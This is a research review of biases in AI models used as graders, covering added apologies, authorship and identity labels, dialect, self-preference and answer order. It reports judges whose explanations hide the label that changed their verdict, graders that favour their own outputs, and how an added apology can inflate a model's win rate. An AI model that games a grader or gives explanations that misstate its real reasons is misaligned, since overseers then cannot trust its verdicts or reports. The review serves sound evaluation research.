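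Eleven judges, all from 2024 or earlier, first compared each answer with its apologetic copy. They could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. For this test, the table gives the apologetic copy's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of comparisons. In a second, more realistic test, the judges compared two different models' answers after the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. For this test, the table gives the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points.

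| Judge | Same answer with and without apology | Answers from two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

As with formatting, the effect shrinks when the answers really differ, but it remains large enough to matter. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, a model that wins 45% of comparisons could win 60% by adding an apology to the start of its answers.

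The other added phrases had much smaller effects. A closing offer of further help changed win rates by at most 2 points. A fake source lowered them by up to 8 points and did not raise them for any judge. The source was the same "Online Safety" website whatever the subject, so marking an answer down for it may have been reasonable.

### Which cues are strongest, and for which judges

The experiments use different measures, so the cues can't be ranked across them. Within each experiment, though, the strongest cues tend to be those that seem to be direct evidence of the quality being graded. An apology suggests safety, "correct code" suggests correctness and a reference suggests truth. A polite closing line or an expert's name is less direct, and had less effect. Markdown is the main exception, since it suggests nothing specific about the content but still determined the grader's choice in most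 of Soumik's pairs.

Zhou and colleagues' figures for the style cues in this section give little support to their conclusion that reasoning before the verdict helps judges resist bias. They base that conclusion on the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi-K2, a large model they don't count among the reasoning judges, had lower rates than all three for formatting, emotional tone and needless specifics, and the second-lowest rate for assertiveness. General ability explains this pattern at least as well as reasoning does. Claude Opus 4.6 likewise outperformed the much smaller Gemma 4 on all four cues in Yin and colleagues' table.

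Greater capability helps less when the judge treats the cue as information about the task. Misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini (20.8 points against 16.1) and Llama 3.1 70B more than the 8B version (19.1 against 11.7). A more capable model may take in comments more fully and give them more weight. In the apology test with identical answers, the larger model was more easily swayed in the GPT-4o and Llama families but less easily swayed in the Claude and Command R families. Operators therefore can't assume that a larger judge will resist a particular cue better, and have to test the judge on the kind of material it will grade.

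## Labels about who wrote the answer

A label identifying an answer's author can change a grader's verdict even when the answer stays the same. Researchers measure this effect with a label-swap design. They take two answers to one question, attach a different label to each, such as "human" and "AI", and have the grader choose the better answer. Then they swap the labels and ask again. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so apart from random variation, any change in the verdict must come from the labels.

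Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave this test to six judges from 2024 and 2025. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a benchmark of creative writing. Below the two answers, the prompt had a sentence about each, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The labels came in six families:

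- Source: a human, a human expert, an AI model or unknown
- Date: 1950 or 2025
- Age of the author: old or young
- Gender: male or female
- Ethnicity: Black or white
- Education: educated or uneducated

The researchers invented all the labels, so in this experiment they said nothing about quality.

### The verdict shift rate

Marioriyad and colleagues call their measure the verdict shift rate, but they describe it in two ways. Their text defines it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels trade places. The captions of their tables define it as a difference:

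verdict shift rate = share of pairs in which the judge picks answer 1 when it has label A − share in which it picks answer 1 when it has label B

Some of the published figures are negative, which a share can't be, so the captions must be the accurate description. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers twice, with the labels swapped the second time. It picks whichever answer has label A in 25 pairs, whichever has label B in 15, and the same answer both times in the other 60. The labels changed 40% of the verdicts, but the difference is 25 − 15 = 10 points. A published figure therefore shows which label the judge favors and the smallest share of verdicts that could have changed. A figure near zero could mean that the labels had no effect, or that they changed many verdicts in both directions.

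With 100 pairs, small shifts could also be due to chance. A 5-point shift would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if it came from five verdicts all changing towards the same label.

### Which labels changed verdicts

Education, date and source had the clearest effects. The table gives the shifts on LitBench in percentage points. Positive figures indicate a preference for the first label named.

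| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16 | +16 | +8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +9 | +7 | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +31 | +45 | +35 |
| Qwen3-235B | +29 | +25 | +74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +71 | +25 | +65 |
| Llama 3 70B | +14 | +11 | +46 |

On ELI5, the date shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points and Llama's by 37, at least about twice as much as on LitBench. A 1950 date might be some reason to distrust a factual explanation, but it is much less reason to distrust a story. Even so, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points.

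Judges also favored older authors, by 7 points with Gemini and 29 with Claude on LitBench. Gender had little overall effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points. Most shifts for ethnicity were 5 points or less, although Llama favored stories with the "Black" label by 8 points. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively neutral about gender and ethnicity. Their figures rule out a strong preference in one direction, but not shifts in both directions that cancel out.

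The researchers also rank the sources, from most to least favored, as expert, human, AI and unknown. The top of this ranking has some support. On ELI5, GPT-4o favored an expert over an unknown source by 18 points and an ordinary human over an unknown source by 7. But GPT-4o and Gemini favored AI over an unknown source by only 2 to 4 points, and 100 pairs are too few to establish a difference that small.

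Other literary experiments found a preference for human authorship. In *The human-authorship halo*, 13 AI models compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. This fell to 29.8% with correct labels and rose to 64.1% with the labels reversed. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have contributed, but the preference was about as strong when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". It persisted even when the labels were "an award-winning AI" and "a human".

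Labeling a text as the judge's own work raised its score in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), but that effect belongs with self-preference.

### Explanations that leave out the label

Each judge in the label-swap experiment also gave a brief reason for its choice. Marioriyad and colleagues calculated a cue acknowledgment rate, the share of these explanations that mention the label. The rate was mostly at or near zero. Four of the six judges never mentioned the date labels on ELI5, and no judge mentioned the source labels in more than 2% of its explanations on either dataset. Gemma and Qwen were the main exceptions, but only on factual questions. The table compares some of the most informative cases.

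| Judge | Label and dataset | Verdict shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, LitBench | +71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education, LitBench | +74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, ELI5 | +32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date, ELI5 | +37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity, ELI5 | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity, ELI5 | 0 | 25% |

An auditor who looked for bias by reading the graders' explanations would misjudge several of these cases. Claude's explanations give no sign that the date mattered, while Qwen's suggest that ethnicity mattered a good deal, although Qwen's verdicts barely shifted overall.

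Qwen's results for education show how much an auditor could miss. Its 200 explanations on LitBench mentioned education 26 times, so at most 26 of the 100 pairs had an explanation that mentioned it. The labels changed the verdict on at least 74 pairs, which means that in at least 48 pairs the verdict changed without either explanation mentioning education.

This mismatch is less surprising because the prompt listed the choice before the reason, so the judges probably wrote their explanations after choosing. A judge can also mention a label and still be swayed by it. Qwen named the date in more than half of its explanations on ELI5, and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is a better audit than reading the explanations, and it takes only one extra run per pair.

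### An experiment on rationalization

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels change a judge's explanations as well as its verdicts. They used five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one AI model had written both summaries, so the two were about equally good. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

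- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: summary 1 has an AI label, and summary 2 has a label naming an older method that copies sentences from the document.
- *Flip*: the two labels trade places.
- *Placebo*: the labels are credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- *Reveal-After*: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and can revise its verdict.

To measure the effect on verdicts, the researchers looked at how the results moved away from those in the blind condition:

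outcome anchoring = movement towards the summary with the favored label / all movement

A score of 1 means that all of the shift followed the label. Because the score is a ratio, even a tiny shift can score 1, so the researchers also report the size of the shift. For explanations, they took cases where the verdict was the same as in the blind condition and measured how much the wording had changed and whether it was closer to a description of the favored label or of the other one.

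Adding authorship labels changed how all five judges chose between summaries, but what the labels said made a difference to only Gemma and Llama. Gemma chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 pairs without labels, in all 1,000 when it had the AI label, and in 800 after the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels shifted the choices by 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under both label orders, and Qwen chose it 750 times under both. Tapwal and colleagues treat these results as anchoring to the labels, but that description is less accurate because three of the judges did not respond to what the labels said. When both summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite different labels.

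The evidence about explanations is also weak. One score measures how often their wording leans towards the favored label, with 0.5 meaning that it leans each way equally often. Mistral had the highest score, about 0.43, so even its explanations leaned towards the other label slightly more often.

The researchers also tested a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge collect evidence before it chooses:

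1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them.
2. It can no longer change these notes, and scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only what they contain.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict, and refers to the notes in its explanation.

With this protocol, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the original labels, compared with 76% to 85% under the ordinary prompt. Asking them to consider the four criteria without fixing the notes first hardly helped, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

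Much of this stability came from ties. The judges declared a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs in the blind condition and at about the same rate when they saw labels. Ties were usually the right verdict for these summaries, and the judges never declared one under the ordinary prompt. But the study gives no comparable results for the protocol on pairs with a clear winner, so the protocol may also make judges miss real differences.

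### Nationality

Sometimes a judge's explanation does reveal the effect of a label. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with different sources, including "a person", "a person from China" and named AI models.

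Agreement fell in all four models when the source was given as a person from China. It fell most in Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points overall. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points in Deepseek Reasoner, 14 in Grok 2 and less than 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models were checking whether a statement matched the supposed view of the person's country, which they distinguish from hostility to a nationality. Deepseek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a proposal for universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the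 proposal didn't fit the American system. Checking for such a match may make some sense in this task, which asked for agreement and didn't define it as quality, but it would be a serious error in grading an argument.

An author's institution can matter too. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), AI reviewers of scientific papers tended to favor authors with higher-ranked affiliations.

### Identity and dialect in the answer itself

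An operator can delete a label, but the answer may also say who wrote it. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put sentences such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" before answers and measured two effects:

auto-influence = share of comparisons in which an answer with prefix 1 beats the same answer with prefix 2 − 0.5

cross-influence = accuracy with prefix 1 on the better answer and prefix 2 on the worse one − accuracy without prefixes

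Researchers trained a Llama 2 reward model on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes as a record of people's preferences. Unlike most reward models, it read both answers together. It preferred an answer that began with "I am a woman" to the same answer without that prefix 98.8% of the time. Any extra sentence might have had some effect, but the model also preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% without prefixes. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to only the better answer raised accuracy by 9. In the same two tests, "I am black" lowered accuracy by 15 points and raised it by 8.

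The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on four Reddit datasets tended to favor women over men and Black writers over white ones. Those trained on Anthropic's data, in which AI models had written the answers, preferred answers without any prefix and favored "I am white" over "I am black". The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but training on the same Reddit data made them alike. The preferences therefore seem to come mainly from the data, though the study doesn't establish what in the data caused them. Adding random prefixes to the training examples greatly reduced the effect on accuracy.

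A writer's dialect can suggest their race even when they don't state it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, each in mainstream American English and in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. A program translated the prompts and answers into African American Language. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one pair, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred the refusal in mainstream English, but in the translated version it preferred the answer that gave "1234".

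The reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. This could be a penalty for the dialect or for awkward translation, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one translation tool's output at 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, nine models favored African American Language, six favored mainstream English and two had no clear preference. This result doesn't show which explanation is right either, because those texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't usually score.

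When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models still preferred a reply in mainstream English. Whether this is a bias depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

### More recent judges

Judges from late 2025 and 2026 seem less sensitive to labels, though the tests also differ. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rate the logic of comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40 out of 5 without a label and 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written. The models' ratings did not differ clearly between any two labels. However,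 a fallacy is visible in the comment itself, so this result may not extend to literary style, where a judge has less to check.

In the most recent study, *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT", and each model rated every combination of text and filename 152 times. Compared with a neutral filename or "Sergey", filenames that named an AI model lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. Texts labelled "Chen" scored on average at most 0.05 points lower than those labelled "Sergey".

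Effects on individual texts were larger than these averages show. Gemini scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.24 points higher under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", but scored a passage from a popular book 0.35 points lower. The largest gap between two filenames on the same text was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude. All the scores were between 2.5 and 6.8, so a gap of 0.85 could easily change a ranking.

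Popov then repeated the test with 90 texts written by AI models. This time all three judges scored texts lower under AI labels than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. For GPT and Gemini, effects that were consistent across texts made up a little over 60% of the variation due to labels. For Claude they made up only 18%, so most of a label's effect depended on the text.

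## Preference for a grader's own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality justifies. A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers near the top, at 2.0 on average.

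*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with answer keys to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly.

### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers proposed two main explanations for this preference in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favor outputs they recognize as their own. They found that the better a model was at identifying its own news summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges instead favor text that is familiar to them. They found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and that AI judges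 gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that was more predictable to the judge.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln P(token given the tokens before it))

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity for that model, because it writes by picking tokens to which it gives a high probability. A judge that favors low-perplexity text could therefore favor its own answers even if it can't tell that it wrote them. It would also favor other models' answers in a similar style.

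Later results give each explanation some support. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, showed nine judges a set of programs and asked whether they had written each one. The judges were 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own programs as in unrelated models' programs when they recognized their own, and 0.72 times as likely when they didn't. Recognition may have caused this leniency, but the programs a model recognizes may also be the most typical of it, and therefore the most familiar. When the researchers compared only familiar programs, meaning those with low perplexity for the judge, the ratio was still 1.48, so familiarity probably isn't the whole cause.

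### Preference within model families

If familiarity matters, a judge should also favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, but no judge saw its own answers.

An obvious measure is how much more often the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers than other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen's family preference was 16.0 percentage points and Yi's was −0.4. But these figures mostly reflected how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers:

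family lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's weaker answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges. The gap was 7.6 points for both families, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adjusting for blind human verdicts, where these were available, didn't reduce the effect.

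Answers from a judge's own model family were also easier for it to predict, with average log-probabilities corresponding to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other answers. Adding this predictability to a regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred, so the drop doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the preference.

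### Self-preference under rubrics

A rubric grader decides one narrow point at a time, which might leave less room for self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a program can check. Some were instructions such as "no commas", from the benchmark IFEval, and others were automatic tests of computer code, from LiveCodeBench. They calculated

overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all failed criteria

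self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own outputs / average rate for unrelated models' outputs

On IFEval, the twelve judges' ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, most were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so it probably overlooked few failures in other models' code, and dividing by that small rate makes the ratio large. A strong programmer's remaining mistakes are also harder to spot. When the researchers compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group.

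HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. But two Llama judges were stricter with their own outputs, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe faults and on topics such as communication. On IFEval, rubric grading produced less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but not clearly less than overall scoring.

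### Self-preference or uncertainty?

A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge answers to it. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, which looks like strong self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allow for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

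excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

Both answers are compared with the same better answer. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this method, using 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the inferior answer came from another model, and the other 10.4% appeared only when it came from the judge itself. The abstract describes the 89.6% differently, but the results for individual judges fit this interpretation. Most of what earlier studies had counted as self-preference was therefore judgment error.

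The Qwen 2.5 models show a clear trend with size that isn't visible in the average. The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
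| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, but almost a third of the largest judge's apparent self-preference remained. The 90% figure may therefore be too high for today's much stronger judges.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested news summaries of the type used in the 2024 recognition study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points *less* than other models' inferior summaries. This is weaker evidence than the results on questions with answer keys, because two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally good, and because the other models were newer.

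Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably reduce a grader's preference for its own outputs. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that it reduced unjustified self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their comparison, the benefit was inconsistent and the Qwen judges often got worse. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer.

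### Judging choices instead of prose

An answer's style is hard to separate from its author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having models judge sets of story constraints instead of text the models had written. Each constraint was a ready-made sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 sets by picking 20 constraints from a pool of 200. The wording was the same for every model, but their choices differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had picked a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

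The same ten models then scored all 300 sets without labels. They gave each set 1 to 7 points for originality, coherence, how much its parts depended on each other, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly. To allow for such differences in quality, and for some judges being stricter than others, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model:

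score = baseline + b × own + judge adjustment + author adjustment + set adjustment

Here "own" is 1 if the judge picked the set and 0 otherwise, so b is the estimated self-preference. With all ten judges, b was +0.18 points and statistically significant. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between sets: at least 81% of each one's ratings fell on two neighboring scores. Such a judge will appear to favor its own sets if the other judges rate those sets low. Without these two judges, b was +0.003 points.

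Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears under blind grading, but their other check is less conclusive. When they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they still estimated self-preference at +0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.44. The effect varied widely between judges, so some may favor their own sets while others favor their rivals'.

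In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a set was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". They paired 40 of each judge's own sets with 40 from other models that the judge had scored about the same without knowing the source. They tested every set with each label. The table gives the average scores.

| Who really picked the set | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
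|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, regardless of who had really picked the set. The real picker had no effect on scores, as expected, since the sets had matching blind scores. All ten judges scored sets higher when the sets were labeled as their own. Compared with the blind scores, six judges raised the scores of sets labeled as their own and lowered the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of sets labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the others.

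The label effect was smaller for full research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### The same answer before different judges

Ansari and colleagues found a clear preference under blind grading. Their main measure compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer:

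rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A positive result means that the author ranked its own answer higher than the other graders did. The ranks in the table follow from the published win rates and averages.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the others | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
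| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The average bias was 1.22 places. Noise could explain some of this bias for the two Qwen judges, because a judge that ranked at random would put its own answers at 4.5 on average, which would look like self-preference if those answers were weak. But random ranking would have moved Opus's and Terra's own answers down instead of up, and given Sol a bias of only about 0.2.

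Removing the rubric left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the judges which model had written each answer lowered the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on another 200 questions, so hiding names does almost nothing to prevent this kind of self-preference. The bias also appeared in simulated conversations with patients, averaging 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the conversation's length.

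This method controls for answer quality, but not for differences in what judges value. GPT-5.6 Sol may prefer a certain way of answering medical questions, regardless of who wrote the answer, and also write that way itself. Its preference might even be justified. Ansari and colleagues are having doctors check the rankings, but that work is not yet finished.

### Where the results conflict

The blind results on story constraints and medical answers look contradictory, even though both studies compare how different judges treat the same material. The main difference is that the medical judges had written the answers they judged. If self-preference depends on a model's own style or way of explaining, it should appear when models judge their medical answers and be weak or absent when they judge sets of ready-made sentences. Chae and colleagues argue that their result counts against familiarity,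 because each model's choices should be familiar to it. But perplexity concerns wording, and every model in their experiment chose from the same sentences. The two studies also differ in subject, models and scoring method, so style may not explain the whole gap.

The results on labels are also compatible. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge can recognize that name as its own. A model's name also brings in the model's reputation, as with the author labels in the previous section.

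The 90% that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty can't be subtracted from the medical result of 1.22 places. The 90% is a share of votes for answers that should have lost, measured before any comparison with other authors, whereas the 1.22 places are what remains after a comparison with other judges.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, using pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when it had written neither. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat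 to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This conflict with the medical study, in which all eight judges favored themselves, including Claude Sonnet 5, is harder to explain away than others.

The two studies differ in their standard of quality as well as in their models and questions. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude will seem to underrate its own answers. The seven outside judges in the medical study could be wrong in the same way. Both studies need better evidence of answer quality before anyone can say whether self-preference is universal.

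### An experiment that would decide

A better test would start with medical answers that doctors had already rated blind. For each judge, researchers could reduce its own answer and another model's answer to plain lists of claims. A third model would write up each list twice, once in the judge's usual style and once in the other model's. Doctors would check that the rewriting hadn't changed the answers' quality, and the researchers would check that text in the judge's style had lower perplexity for that judge. All the judges would then score all four versions several times.

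If a judge favored its own style regardless of who supplied the claims, familiarity would be the better explanation. If it favored its own claims in either style, it would be responding to content, and the researchers could use the doctors' ratings to check whether that preference was justified. To test for recognition, they could repeat the grading with every version labeled "another language model". The label should weaken a preference that depends on the judge identifying the text as its own, but not one that depends on familiar wording.

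## Order, other opinions and irrelevant text around the answer

An operator who asks a judge to compare two answers has to put one of them first, and that choice can decide the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of answers in 2023, most of their judges favored the first position. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is unrelated to Soumik's, studied the effect in 15 judges with over 150,000 evaluations. They took answers from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a benchmark of software development, showed each pair in both orders and calculated three measures:

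- *Repetition stability* is the share of runs on an identical prompt that give the judge's most common choice.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always the first position) to +1 (always the second).

The published formula for preference fairness multiplies counts by proportions, but it simplifies to a subtraction:

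preference fairness = share of pairs leaning to the second position − share leaning to the first

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, whichever answer comes second in 20, and whichever comes first in 10. Its consistency is 0.70 and its fairness is +0.10.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
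|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when given the same prompt again, but it changed its verdict on 24% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers were swapped, so randomness can't explain the effect of order. Which position a grader favors also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored neither position overall on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second on DevBench, so a fixed adjustment to one position's score can't correct the bias.

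A judge can be very stable and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs (0.992) and one of the strongest position biases.

### Why close calls are more sensitive to order

Shi and colleagues report that order mattered most when two answers were close in quality, and that the answers' length hardly mattered. They measured the gap in quality by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, counting a pair as half a win if the grader's choice changed when the answers were swapped. This way of counting partly produces the first result. If 60% of a model's comparisons are inconsistent in this way, its win rate must be between 30% and 70%, so the gap will look small however different the answers are.

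In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models judge which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, using pairs that human assessors had graded differently. Swapping the order of the passages changed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, and more often when the human grades were closer. Even when one passage had the top grade and the other was graded irrelevant, the verdict changed almost a third of the time.

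Order seems to be becoming less of a problem. Lukassen and colleagues found almost no sensitivity to it in their 2026 judges, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that stronger judges have less position bias, though still some.

### Opinions from other agents

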